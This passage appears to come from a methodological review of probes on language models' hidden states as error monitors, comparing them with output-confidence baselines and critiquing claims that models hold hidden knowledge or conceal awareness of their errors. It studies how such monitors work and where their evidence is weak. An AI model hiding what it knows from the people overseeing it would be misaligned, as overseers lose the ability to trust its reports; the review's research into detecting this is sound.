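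The second check applied a probe with random, untrained weights to the same hidden states. It scored close to zero in most models but 0.213 in Gemma 3 1B, so more than half of the trained probe's 0.388 in that model required no learning. Confidence controls also absorbed only 21% of the probe's score in this model, compared with 49% to 76% in the other twelve. Carmichael attributes both results to an unusual geometry in the model's hidden states, since the larger Gemma 3 4B showed neither. The revised version lists 0.216 for the trained probe on Gemma 3 1B, so the original 0.388 should not count as strong evidence of a hidden signal.

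Like control tasks, neither check bears on overlap with the output, since a probe that had learned only the model's confidence would pass both.

### The claim about architecture

The paper's central claim is that a model's architecture determines whether any of this signal remains after training. The main evidence comes from Pythia, a family of models trained on the same text in nearly the same way. The models with 24 layers and 16 attention heads per layer scored about 0.10, and six other configurations scored between 0.21 and 0.38.

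Only two Pythia model sizes have the low-scoring configuration of 24 layers and 16 heads, plus a version of one of them trained on text with duplicates removed. No other Pythia model has either 24 layers or 16 heads, so the effects of layer count and head count cannot be separated. The permutation test gives p = 0.036, or one in 28, the smallest value possible when picking two models out of eight. The score also depends on when in training it is measured. Pythia 1.4B scored 0.214 at step 64,000, within the higher band, and 0.106 at the end. Outside Pythia, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same number of layers and heads as each other but scored 0.313 and 0.093, so these counts alone do not determine the score. The first version of the paper attributed 88.7% of the variance in scores to the model's family, and the revised version attributed 56.8%.

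### What the remaining signal catches

A partial correlation of 0.29 does not show how many errors a monitor would catch, so Carmichael flagged the worst 20% of tokens by the probe's score and, separately, the worst 20% by output confidence, then counted the errors that only the probe had flagged. Any token with a loss above the median counted as an error. On GPT-2 124M, 14.4% of errors were flagged only by the probe.

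A monitor that disagrees with another will always catch some errors the other misses, even if it is useless. Carmichael calculated that flagging 20% of GPT-2's tokens at random would have caught errors that confidence missed, equal to 13.0% of all errors. The probe's advantage over random flagging was therefore 1.4 percentage points. When each monitor flagged 10% of tokens, the advantage was 2.3 points.

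The same caution applies to the paper's most practical claim, that a probe trained on Wikipedia caught wrong answers on a medical exam that confidence missed. Qwen 2.5 7B got 40% of the questions wrong. When the probe and confidence each flagged 20% of the answers, 13.4% of all errors were flagged by the probe but not by confidence. The paper gives no chance level for this task, but we can bound it by replacing the probe with random flagging. If confidence flagged only errors, it would catch half of them, and random flagging would catch a fifth of the other half, adding 10% of all errors. If confidence were no better than guessing, random flagging would add 16%. The 13.4% lies between these figures, so it does not show that the probe helped.

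On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the probe also failed among confident wrong answers, where it would have been most useful. Its AUROC there was between 0.499 and 0.568 in the three models tested.

### Predicting whether a model will notice its mistake

Other studies have used nested regression on whole answers instead of single tokens. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 trivia questions and rate its confidence in words, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". They then showed the model each question with the answer it had given, asked whether that answer was correct, and finally asked it to answer the question again.

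The probes were trained on the hidden state at the line break right after the answer. In a causal transformer, a hidden state depends only on the text up to its own position, so the later request to check the answer could not have influenced it. The baselines were regressions on measures such as the answer's log-probability and the confidence rating.

| What the regression predicts | AUROC of baseline | AUROC of probe |
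|---|---|---|
| Whether the model says its answer is correct | 0.908 | 0.986 |
| Whether it changes a wrong answer | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Whether a changed answer is now right | 0.475 | 0.614 |

The probe's score correlates at 0.91 with the difference between the log-probabilities of "Y" and "N" when the model gives its verdict, so the first row is weaker evidence of information beyond the output than it looks. The baseline had to leave this difference out because its sign is the verdict. The probe therefore predicts well an output that comes a few tokens later. This shows that much of the model's verdict is already readable before anyone asks for it, but not that the model holds a private verdict different from the one it gives.

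The verdict contains information that the answer's probability lacks. Among wrong answers, the answer's log-probability did not predict whether the model would notice the mistake (AUROC 0.481), while the confidence rating did (0.737). On the same subset, the paper reports AUROCs of 0.958 and 0.892 for the probe in two analyses, both well above the best baseline of 0.715.

The third row is a better test of hidden information because its baseline included the strength of the verdict. It covers the 856 questions on which the model had been wrong and changed its answer. The output measures barely predicted whether the new answer would be right. The best single measure scored 0.531, so the baseline's 0.475 mostly reflects noise from combining weak predictors, and the probe's advantage is closer to 0.08 than 0.14. The result held after controlling for how often the model got the question right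 in 20 sampled attempts.

Some of this advantage may come from the type of question. In a separate check, a classifier given only word frequencies and text lengths predicted whether the second answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.585, although these features added nothing when Kumaran and colleagues combined them with the output measures. The signal is modest in the main experiment, but it does not appear to be limited to one model. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the probe reached 0.774 when predicting whether the second answer was correct after an error, compared with 0.568 for the baseline.

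### Two kinds of confidence and the decision to abstain

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether models rely on confidence when they decide not to answer, in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. Four models first answered 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions with no option to abstain. The researchers recorded the probability of each chosen answer, rescaled to match the model's accuracy. In a separate pass, they showed the model its answer and recorded how confident it said it was, in words. Later they gave the models the same questions with an option to abstain.

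Answer probability and the model's verbal rating correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4. In nested regressions, each predicted abstention after the other was included, in all four models, even though the verbal rating was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Both measures are outputs, so this result is not evidence of hidden information. It matters for the design of controls because a probe that merely anticipated the verbal rating would still predict abstention after controlling for answer probability, and could be mistaken for evidence of hidden information.

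The researchers also trained linear probes on Gemma 3 27B's hidden state at the last token before the answer. The hidden state explained 58% of the variance in answer confidence and 39% of the variance in the verbal rating. Adding it to a regression that already contained the other confidence measure raised R² by 0.45 for answer confidence and by 0.27 for the verbal rating. These increases are not direct evidence about abstention.

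We should expect the gain of 0.45, because the model computes its answer probabilities from the last layer at that same token. The gain of 0.27 is more informative, because the model gives its verbal rating later and in response to a different prompt. Kumaran and colleagues interpret the two gains as evidence of a richer internal representation from which both measures derive. But after they removed both confidence measures, the information about correctness that remained in the hidden state predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.51, close to guessing.

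### A circuit measure with confidence in the regression

The method also works for measures that are not probes. De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, studied why models that can solve "44 + 22" often fail on "forty-four plus twenty-two". They used attribution patching to estimate how much each unit in the network contributed to the model's preference for its answer to the addition over its answer to the matching subtraction. The top 1% of units on problems written in digits formed the "numeric circuit". The "loading" of a problem written in words was the sum of those units' contributions on that problem.

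Loading predicted which word problems the models would solve. Because loading is defined partly by the model's own output preference, some overlap with confidence was likely. The researchers therefore put loading into a regression for one model, Llama 3.1 8B, along with the answer's log-probability, the entropy at the point of answering, and the scores of two trained probes. The table shows how much of the variance in correctness they attributed to loading and to entropy.

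| Language | Circuit loading | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| English | 11.0% | 11.9% |
| Spanish | 5.3% | 20.4% |
| Italian | 6.0% | 11.1% |

Loading remained significant in all three languages and did at least as well as either probe. De Varda and colleagues say that loading is not the strongest predictor, and in Spanish entropy accounted for almost four times as much as it did. The regression also did not control for the size of the preference that attribution patching divides among the units, which is the control closest to loading's formula. So we can't tell how much of loading's contribution comes from where the computation takes place and how much from the strength of the model's preference.

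### Confidence comes after the hidden state

Analysts usually control for a variable to remove the effect of a common cause. Hot weather increases both ice-cream sales and drownings, so controlling for temperature removes a misleading correlation between them. But a model computes output confidence from its hidden states, so confidence at a given token is an effect of what the probe reads. Controlling for it can remove a real internal signal simply because the model used that signal.

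Suppose a model has an internal error signal with variance 1, and a probe reads it perfectly. The loss is the signal plus independent noise of equal variance, so the probe and the loss correlate at 0.71. Output uncertainty is also the signal plus independent noise. If that noise has variance 1, the partial correlation between probe and loss, controlling for output uncertainty, is 0.58. If the model's outputs reflect the signal more closely, so that the noise has variance 0.1, the partial correlation drops to 0.29, even though the probe and the signal are unchanged.

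When a probe's signal is "absorbed by confidence", the output carries the same information. This does not mean that the signal derives from the output, since for a single token the model computes the probed activations first. The distinction hardly matters to someone deciding whether to install a monitor, because reading the signal from the output takes less work. But the absorbed part may be the most interesting one for studying how the model represents its own errors, because it is the part that shows up in the model's behaviour.

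Conditioning on an effect can also create a correlation. Suppose a model's uncertainty is the sum of a question's real difficulty and an unrelated bias, such as a tendency to hedge on medical topics, and that errors depend only on difficulty. A probe that reads the bias has no correlation with errors. But among questions with the same uncertainty, a larger bias means a smaller difficulty, so the partial correlation is −1. The probe can be used to correct the confidence score, but it isn't an error detector. Carmichael's results for Pythia 410M show a mild effect of this general kind, with the correlation rising from 0.175 to 0.212 after controlling for the norm.

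### Controls that leave some of the output behind

A regression control can also remove too little of the output confidence. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, showed that when a covariate is a noisy measure of what it stands for, regression often shows a contribution from a new variable that actually adds nothing. The false-positive rate rises with sample size and can approach 100%.

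Suppose a probe, the loss and a confidence score each correlate at 0.8 with the model's true uncertainty and are otherwise unrelated. Any two of them then correlate at 0.64. Controlling for the true uncertainty would reduce the correlation between the probe and the loss to zero, but controlling for the confidence score reduces it only to 0.39.

The highest softmax probability can be computed exactly from the logits, so it has no measurement noise. But it captures only part of the information in the output, and controlling for an incomplete summary has the same effect as controlling for a noisy one. For example, the result for Qwen 2.5 7B fell from 0.240 to 0.103 when Carmichael added entropy as a control.

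Linear regression also removes only the straight-line part of a relationship, so a probe can improve the prediction just by capturing the curved part, as in the earlier example of a score and its square. The relationship between confidence and expected loss is curved even when a model's probabilities are accurate. For a choice between two tokens, the expected loss is 0.69 when the higher probability is 0.5, 0.56 when it is 0.75, and 0 when it is 1.

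Carmichael checked for this by replacing the linear regression with a small neural network. In GPT-2 124M, the remaining correlation barely changed, from 0.282 to 0.289, so curvature in these two controls does not explain it. In Llama 3.2 3B, the correlation fell from 0.091 to −0.005, so curvature may explain all of the correlation that remained after the linear control.

### Residuals that bring the confound back

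Subtracting the effect of confidence from a probe's inputs can also add information about confidence to them. Some researchers residualize the inputs by fitting a line that predicts each activation from confidence, then subtracting the prediction. Suppose a unit's activation is exactly 0 on most tokens, and its fitted line is 0.2 times confidence minus 0.1. On each of those tokens the residual is 0.1 minus 0.2 times confidence, so confidence can be calculated exactly from the residual, even though the original activation carried almost no information about it.

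A nonlinear probe can learn to pick out the inactive tokens and recover confidence from their residuals. A linear probe gains little from those tokens, because the residuals have no linear correlation with confidence over the whole dataset. The safest approach is to test whether the probe can predict confidence from the residualized inputs. Researchers should also fit the regression on training data only, because coefficients fitted on the full dataset carry information from the test set into training.

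Carmichael residualized the loss, not the hidden states, so inactive units could not cause this problem. Overfitting is also unlikely to matter much, since the regression has three coefficients and the training set for GPT-2 124M has about 270,000 tokens.

Turning residuals into yes-or-no labels is a more serious concern, because the labels can be related to confidence even after the regression has removed it from the residuals. Suppose the residuals for three uncertain tokens are −1, −1 and 2, and those for three confident tokens are 0.1, 0.1 and −0.2. Both groups average zero, but one in three uncertain tokens has a loss above the regression's prediction, compared with two in three confident tokens. A probe can therefore score above chance on the labels by reading confidence alone. This may partly explain why Carmichael's probe, although trained on a target meant to exclude confidence,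 still lost about half of its correlation when he controlled for confidence.

Carmichael's target and score use the same two controls. If those controls miss part of the output, that part remains in the labels, the probe learns it, and the partial correlation rises as a result. Carmichael argues that simple hand-designed readouts of the same activations failed to predict the target and that trained probes failed on some models. These failures show that the target is not trivial to predict, but a probe that succeeds could still be using output information that both controls miss.

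Controls that were not used to build the target give a fairer test. Carmichael ran two, and for GPT-2 124M the probe's remaining score was 0.196 with entropy and 0.099 with the output-layer predictor. These figures better estimate what the probe adds beyond the model's output than the 0.282 from the standard controls.

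## Error detectors: what hidden states add to output signals

Regression controls remove confidence from a trained probe's score. For someone building an error detector, the more direct question is whether a detector that already uses the model's outputs ranks answers better when it also uses the hidden states.

The conditional gain measures how much hidden states add to output signals. For error detectors, it is the difference in AUROC between two classifiers that score the same held-out answers. One uses all the output signals, such as text, token probabilities and agreement between repeated samples, and the other also uses the hidden states.

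Papers more often report only a probe's AUROC. That figure measures how well hidden states detect errors, but a probe with a very high AUROC may add almost no information beyond what the output already provides.

### A combined baseline for cybersecurity questions

In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) ran the full comparison on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They chose two cybersecurity tasks because the field has standard catalogues for checking answers. In the open-recall task, the model reads a description of an attack technique or software weakness and gives its catalogue identifier. An answer counts as an error if it contains an identifier that does not exist, so a real identifier for the wrong entry is not counted. In the multiple-choice task, the model picks one of four options. Qwen made errors in 8% of 8,664 open answers and 18% of 1,750 multiple-choice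 answers.

The baseline has five blocks of information, including the prompt.

| Block | Open recall | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Answer identity | The identifiers given | The letter chosen |
| Surface form | Length, layout, number and position of identifiers | Option lengths and shared words |
| Text | The full answer | The text of the chosen option |
| Generation signals | Token probabilities, entropy, agreement between samples, stated confidence | Margins and entropy over the four letters, agreement between samples |
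| Prompt | The prompt and the type of task | The question and all four options |

A text block can have up to 100,000 word and character features, while the generation block has 14 for open recall and six for multiple choice. Because the blocks differ so much in size, Li and colleagues combined them by two-level stacking. First, a separate logistic regression for each block gives every answer an error score. Then another logistic regression combines the five scores. The fused detector differs from this one only in that it also receives a sixth score, from a probe on the hidden states.

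A classifier's scores are more accurate on its own training data than on new data, so the researchers trained the second level only on scores for answers that the first-level classifiers had not seen. They also kept all answers to the same prompt on one side of each split, and fixed the probed layer in advance at 70% of the model's depth.

Stacking can lose information. If the combined baseline did worse than its best single block, the hidden states might appear to help just by making up the loss. Before looking at the labels, the researchers therefore set a non-inferiority check, which required the lower confidence bound of the baseline's AUROC minus each block's to be above the tolerance of −0.02. Both models passed on both tasks.

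| Model and task | Hidden states alone | Output baseline | Both | Gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, open recall | 0.9438 | 0.9889 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 | 0.0006 to 0.0028 |
| Llama, open recall | 0.9148 | 0.9712 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 | 0.0014 to 0.0075 |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.8292 | 0.8198 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 | 0.0189 to 0.0389 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.7916 | 0.7465 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 | 0.0447 to 0.0751 |

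Adding hidden states to the baseline helped in all four cases, but least on open recall, where they scored highest alone. On Qwen's multiple-choice answers, hidden states alone beat the baseline by only 0.009, but adding them to the baseline raised its score by 0.029, so the two caught partly different errors.

Some of that 0.029 comes from stacking losses. Qwen's generation signals alone scored 0.8256, slightly above the combined baseline, so the fused detector beats the best single block by 0.023. A stricter check required the lower bound of the gain to exceed the 0.02 tolerance. Of the four results, only Llama's multiple-choice gain passed.

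### Ceilings and weak baselines

Qwen's open-recall baseline of 0.9889 left room for a gain of at most 0.0111, even from a perfect detector.

The baseline was this high because the label was easy to predict from the answers alone. A classifier given only the identifiers scored 0.9826. The label depends entirely on whether an identifier exists, and Qwen's 693 wrong answers used just 238 invented identifiers, so a classifier could do well by memorising which ones were fake.

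Li and colleagues tried to keep any identifier from appearing in both the training and test sets, but shared prompts and identifiers linked 99% of the answers into one group. They then divided the identifiers into five sets and tested on each in turn, judging an answer only by its identifiers in that set. The baseline's AUROC dropped to 0.809 and the gain rose to 0.029, with an interval from 0.014 to 0.043. The baseline narrowly failed the non-inferiority check, so this gain may be slightly overstated. Even so, the gain in the main analysis seems to be tiny in large part because the baseline there had little room to improve.

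A weak baseline can inflate the gain from adding hidden states. Llama usually explained its multiple-choice answers, writing a median of 886 characters, but the original baseline included only the text of the chosen option. When the researchers added the full response, the baseline's score rose from 0.7465 to 0.7689, while the fused detector's barely changed, from 0.8061 to 0.8075. The gain fell from 0.0596 to 0.0387 (95% interval 0.0264 to 0.0515), so about a third of the original gain came from leaving visible text out of the baseline. Qwen normally replied with a single letter, and its gain hardly changed, from 0.0289 to 0.0277.

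Dividing each gain by the gap between the baseline and a perfect score gives a rough comparison of tasks with different room for improvement. On open recall, the hidden states closed 14% of that gap in both models. On multiple choice with the stricter baseline, they closed 16% for Qwen and 17% for Llama. The two tasks differ much less by this measure than they do in raw gains.

Removing the generation signals produced the most extreme case. Qwen's multiple-choice baseline fell to 0.568, and the gain rose to 0.257, almost nine times the original. But the fused detector's score dropped from 0.849 to 0.825. A paper that reported only the gain would make the worse detector look better.

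Baselines also often omit question difficulty. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* tested a small model on 599 synthetic logic questions, using its text up to the final-answer line. Hidden states added 0.095 to a baseline of length and token probabilities. When the baseline also included prompt length and the number of proof steps, the gain fell to 0.032, with an interval from −0.031 to 0.098.

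The cybersecurity baseline could also be stronger. Its text classifiers represent explanations crudely, by counting words and short character sequences, and it uses only summaries of the letter probabilities, not the full logits. Some of the remaining gain may therefore come from output information that the baseline did not use.

The gain also depends on how well the probe reads the hidden states. Replacing Qwen's linear probe with a small neural network cut the multiple-choice gain to 0.0045, with an interval that included zero. For open recall, taking hidden states from separate statements asserting that each identifier exists raised the probe's own AUROC from 0.944 to 0.978, but the gain only rose from 0.0016 to 0.0043.

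### Probes against a single confidence score

Most studies compare a probe with one output measure at a time. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, gave seven models 500 trivia questions and trained probes to predict which answers were wrong. Their main baseline, which needed no training, was the probability the model gave to its own answer, adjusted for length.

| Model | Probe | Confidence | Difference |
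|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 117M | 0.677 | 0.645 | +0.032 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.583 | 0.575 | +0.008 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.668 | 0.711 | −0.043 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.726 | 0.749 | −0.023 |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 0.705 | 0.730 | −0.025 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.660 | 0.761 | −0.101 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.671 | 0.752 | −0.081 |

The figures above come from the paper's results table, where the differences match the AUROCs beside them. The introduction gives different gaps for the two largest models, 0.157 for Pythia and 0.087 for Qwen, and the abstract repeats the Pythia figure.

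Confidence beat the probe in every model except the two smallest, even though Roy and colleagues favoured the probe by reporting it at its best layer and the best of five token positions. They gave no intervals for the differences, so the smaller ones may be noise. They also did not combine the two measures, so the probes may still have detected errors that confidence missed, as Qwen's open-recall probe did despite scoring 0.045 below its baseline.

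Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, tested both the direct comparison and the combination, but on a different kind of failure. They looked for physics problems on which an irrelevant detail lowers a model's confidence in the correct answer. One problem asks for the kinetic energy of a 2 kg object moving at 6 metres per second and also mentions the floor area of the laboratory. As the stated floor area increased from 10 to 80 square metres, Qwen2.5-7B kept giving the correct answer, 36 joules, but the probability it gave to that answer fell by almost two-thirds.

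The main comparison used 135 problems, each in four versions. A problem counted as sensitive if the log-probability of the correct answer fell by at least 0.5 between the first version and any other. A probe on the hidden state at the end of the prompt predicted sensitivity with an AUROC of 0.760. A classifier that used only the entropy of the next-token distribution reached 0.727. The difference was 0.033, with an interval from −0.074 to 0.141, so the study could not establish which was better. The probe's advantage would have looked much larger if the only baseline had been a classifier based on the words of the prompt, which scored 0.651.

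Mishra and colleagues also combined nine measurements that need no hidden states, including entropy and prompt length. Adding hidden states raised the AUROC of this baseline from 0.705 to 0.772, a gain of 0.067 with an interval from −0.001 to 0.137. However, the baseline scored 0.022 lower than entropy alone, which would have failed the non-inferiority check in the cybersecurity study. Compared with entropy alone, the gain is only 0.045. The hidden states were also likely to overlap somewhat with the output, because the label is itself a change in the model's output probabilities.

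### Mistakes made with confidence

Output confidence is least useful when a model is confidently wrong, as often happens on the misconception questions in TruthfulQA. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models these questions with a correct or incorrect answer attached, then trained probes to tell the two apart. In the four models for which they also report output measures, the probes scored 0.80 to 0.94.

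The output measures in the same models scored 0.44 to 0.64. One of them was P(True), the probability that a model answers "Yes" when asked whether an answer is correct. This measure is close to a yes/no margin. Cho and colleagues compared P(True) with a simple hidden-state detector in Qwen2-7B on four question sets. The detector measures whether a hidden state is closer to the average for correct answers or for incorrect ones.

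| Question set | P(True) | Hidden-state detector |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.477 | 0.929 |
| SciQ (science) | 0.952 | 0.967 |
| FEVER (fact checking) | 0.931 | 0.963 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.925 | 0.914 |

The paper reports P(True) for this model on TruthfulQA as 0.64 in one table and 0.477 in another, but the detector scores far higher than either. On the other three datasets, the methods score nearly the same. The researchers attribute the difference to the misconceptions in TruthfulQA, because if a model has learned a false answer as true, its output probabilities reflect that.

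That explanation is plausible, but the detector also had the advantage of learning from labelled TruthfulQA answers, while P(True) used no labels. When the researchers trained probes on TruthfulQA alone and tested them on the other three sets, the average AUROC ranged from 0.39 to 0.66 across eight models. Part of the TruthfulQA result may therefore reflect differences between correct and incorrect answers that are specific to that dataset. The researchers did test paraphrases, but these only added openings such as "Simply put" to the same answers.

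On CommonsenseQA, the detector was also better at judging supplied answers than at detecting Qwen2-7B's own errors, which is what an error detector would need to do in practice. Its AUROC was 0.957 for supplied answers but 0.688 for the answers the model chose itself.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, examined confident judgements in 15 models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. They asked each model whether claims were true and kept the half on which its probability of "yes" was furthest from 0.5. On that half, they compared the AUROC of a probe with the AUROC of the probability itself. The table gives the median advantage of a mean-difference probe, which uses the difference between the average hidden states of true and false claims, and of a logistic regression probe.

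| Dataset | Confident judgements that were wrong | Mean-difference probe | Logistic probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 39% | +0.18 | +0.30 |
| RTE (does one text imply another?) | 26% | +0.051 | +0.019 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 18% | +0.008 | +0.073 |
| BoolQ (questions about a passage) | 17% | +0.021 | +0.116 |

Gorbett and colleagues argue that a probe adds little where confident models are usually right. TruthfulQA fits this argument well. RTE fits less well because it has the second-highest error rate but the smallest advantage for the logistic probe, though it is by far the smallest dataset, with 277 claims.

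The medians hide large differences between models. For Llama 405B, the probes' advantage on TruthfulQA was only 0.03 with one probe and 0.06 with the other. For the much older GPT-J-6B, it was 0.46 and 0.50 on film reviews, where many other models showed almost none. The baseline is easy to beat when a model is bad at answering yes-or-no questions. The way the researchers selected claims can weaken the baseline further. If a model answers "yes" to nearly everything, the half of the claims it is most confident about are those with the highest probabilities of "yes", which leaves little variation to rank them by.

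The comparison used labels to train the probes but not the output-based measure. The researchers argue that training would not help the latter, because rescaling a single probability would leave its ranking of the claims unchanged. That is correct for a single probability, but the output contains much more information, and the cybersecurity study shows that a trained combination of output signals can be a strong baseline.

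### What a text baseline can miss

A model's written reasoning is also part of its output. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) tested whether this reasoning contains the same information about errors as the hidden states. They had Qwen2.5-3B solve competition mathematics problems step by step, then tried to predict from the first step whether the final answer would be wrong. A classifier based on word frequencies in that step scored 0.590, while a probe on the hidden state scored 0.787. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the model conceals an awareness of its errors.

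The result does not fully support that conclusion. A word-frequency classifier cannot follow an algebraic argument, so it would miss a wrong equation made of ordinary symbols. The text classifier also received only the first step, whereas the hidden state depends on the original problem too, so the probe could succeed partly by recognising hard problems.

To check whether the probe detected only difficulty, the researchers generated five solutions to each of 50 problems and compared correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem. Incorrect solutions received higher error scores on average, by 0.55 to 0.69 standard deviations in three models but only 0.13 in Qwen2.5-14B. The probe therefore detects more than difficulty in at least some models, though this check covered complete solutions, not first steps.

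A better text-based predictor can close the apparent gap with a hidden-state probe. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, a language model fine-tuned to read the first 48 tokens of reasoning predicted correctness about as well as a probe on the hidden states. That experiment used a different model and logic questions, so it does not establish whether the same is true of the mathematics result. It does show that when a text-based predictor does worse than a hidden-state probe, the text may still contain the information.

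For complete solutions, Yuan and colleagues used stronger output baselines but tested them one at a time. Their probe scored 0.953, compared with 0.823 for agreement among five samples, 0.721 for P(True) and 0.676 for the solution's log-probability. The probe's lead of 0.13 over the best baseline makes some conditional gain likely. The size of that gain is uncertain, partly because they never combined the baselines and because another table in the paper, based on 89 solutions, gives the full-solution probe a score of 0.800.

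### Predictions before the answer

Supporters of probes reasonably argue that, although these gains are small, a probe can give a warning earlier than most output measures, which require a finished answer. An early warning could let a system look up a source or pass the question to a person before the model writes anything.

Roy and colleagues argue that their probes are useful because they can detect likely errors before the model answers. At the end of the prompt, the probe scored 0.663 on Pythia 1.4B and 0.630 on Qwen2.5 7B. Confidence in the finished answer was more accurate, at 0.749 and 0.752, but it was available too late to prevent the answer.

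The claim that output methods "structurally cannot" provide early warning is true of measures that need the whole answer, but a model computes a next-token distribution as soon as it finishes reading the prompt. The entropy baseline in *Confidence Without Cause* came from the same pass over the prompt and nearly tied with the probe. A probe that reads the end of the prompt should therefore be compared with an output baseline from the same point.

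The claim that the signal peaks before generation is also uncertain. Roy and colleagues compared the probe's accuracy before the first token with its accuracy four tokens later, in seven models. They report that the smallest p-value, 0.012, survives the Holm–Bonferroni correction for multiple tests. With seven tests, it would have to be below about 0.007, so none of the seven results does.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* gives better evidence for early prediction. Its main model has 2.6 billion parameters and runs the same 48 layers four times for each token. An earlier version of the test cut each answer at the final-answer line, but 56% of the 1,557 answers checked later had already stated the correct conclusion before that line. The new test used only the first 48 tokens of reasoning and excluded answers that had already stated a conclusion within them. The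 probe predicted whether the final answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token confidence.

Question difficulty explains an unknown share of that result. On 1,164 further questions with deeper proofs, a baseline of token confidence and simple facts about the question did about as well as the probe. Adding hidden states to the baseline raised its AUROC by about 0.05, but this estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. However, in 73 pairs of correct and incorrect answers to the same question, the probe scored the correct answer higher 74% of the time. Difficulty cannot explain this, since it is the same for both answers.

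The early probe's advantage disappeared once the model had finished several answers to each question. When the baseline included how often those answers agreed, adding the probe did not measurably improve decisions about whether to abstain. An early reading may still help someone who wants to avoid generating the extra answers.

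## Claims that a model knows more than it says

An error detector only has to predict that an answer is wrong. Some researchers make the stronger claim that a model's hidden states can identify the right answer to a question the model gets wrong. They call this hidden knowledge. To test for it, they score the same candidate answers once from the hidden states (the internal score) and once from the output (the external score). If the internal score identifies right answers more reliably, they conclude that the model knows more than it says. The size of the gap depends on both scores, and researchers have used very different external scores.

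### Correct answers behind wrong ones

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained linear probes to predict whether a model's response was correct. The probes used the hidden state at the last token of the answer within the response, for example "Hartford" in a longer sentence about the capital of Connecticut. On trivia questions, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.85 for Mistral 7B, compared with 0.75 for the best logit-based measure. For Llama 3 8B, the figures were 0.83 and 0.79.

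Orgad and colleagues then sampled 30 answers to each question and let the probe choose one. They compared its choices with the answer the model gives when it always picks the likeliest next token, the most frequent of the 30 answers, and a random one. The probe's choices were more accurate on all three tasks, by 30 to 40 percentage points for some types of question. The gains were largest where the model showed no preference for the right answer across its samples. They conclude that a model may encode the correct answer and still consistently generate a wrong one.

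The external score in this experiment is what the model generates and how often. Orgad and colleagues used the logit measure as a baseline for detecting errors, but did not use it to choose among the same 30 answers. Some of the largest gains also follow from how they grouped the questions. In one group, a single wrong answer makes up at least half of each question's samples, so choosing the most frequent answer fails by definition.

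Another of their results suggests that the probes may be re-measuring the model's output. Probes trained on one dataset usually scored above chance on other datasets, but they rarely beat the logit measure on those datasets, and the logit measure needs no training.

### A definition of hidden knowledge

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) define the claim formally. For each question, they collect correct and incorrect candidate answers and form every pair of one correct and one incorrect answer. A scoring function's knowledge of the question, K, is the share of pairs in which the correct answer has the higher score. K is like an AUROC within a single question. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal function has a higher average K than every external function, by more than chance would explain. External functions may use anything computed from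 the model's token probabilities.

Nobody can test every external function, so Gekhman and colleagues chose three:

- the probability of generating the answer, which is the product of its token probabilities;
- the same probability adjusted for the answer's length;
- P(True), which comes from asking the model whether the answer is correct.

The internal function was a linear probe trained on other questions. The test set had about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers, added the right one if it was missing, and had a language model label every answer. The probe's K was higher than that of the best external score in all 12 combinations of model and question type. The relative gap averaged 40% and ranged by model from 14% for Llama 3 8B to 57% for Gemma 2 9B.

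One of their examples shows how much the choice of external score matters. They asked Gemma which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus whose model number is also the name of a BMW engine. Pairing each of the two correct candidate answers with each of the four incorrect ones gives eight pairs.

| Score | Top answer | Pairs ranked correctly | Probe's relative advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | BMW | 3 of 8 | 167% |
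| The same, adjusted for length | BMW | 2 of 8 | 300% |
| P(True) | Volvo Buses, tied with BMW Group | 5 of 8 | 60% |
| Probe | Volvo Buses | 8 of 8 | |

P(True) was the best external score in every setting, and Llama's gap is small mainly because P(True) did well on that model. The headline figure would have been much larger without P(True) and smaller with a better external score. The probe was trained on labelled answers, but the three external scores had no training. A classifier trained on the output probabilities would also count as external under the study's definition, and Li and colleagues found that such combined baselines can be strong. The study therefore shows that a probe beats three common external scores, which is weaker than its definition requires.

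For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 samples. This is good evidence that sampling understates what a model can recognise. It is weaker evidence that the logits understate it too, because a model can also recognise an answer through P(True), the probability it gives to "True" when asked whether the answer is correct.

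The practical gain was small. Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 samples gave 23.7% accuracy on average, compared with 21.2% for the model's ordinary answer and 22.3% for the most probable sample. For Gemma, which had the largest gap in K, the probe beat the most probable sample by only half a percentage point.

### One model and one benchmark, with two different gaps

Two studies of multiple-choice questions measured the same models on the same benchmarks with different external scores. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) showed the model a question followed by one candidate answer at a time. Their external score was the length-adjusted log-probability of the answer's text, and their internal score came from a mean-difference probe fitted to right and wrong answers to 50 questions.

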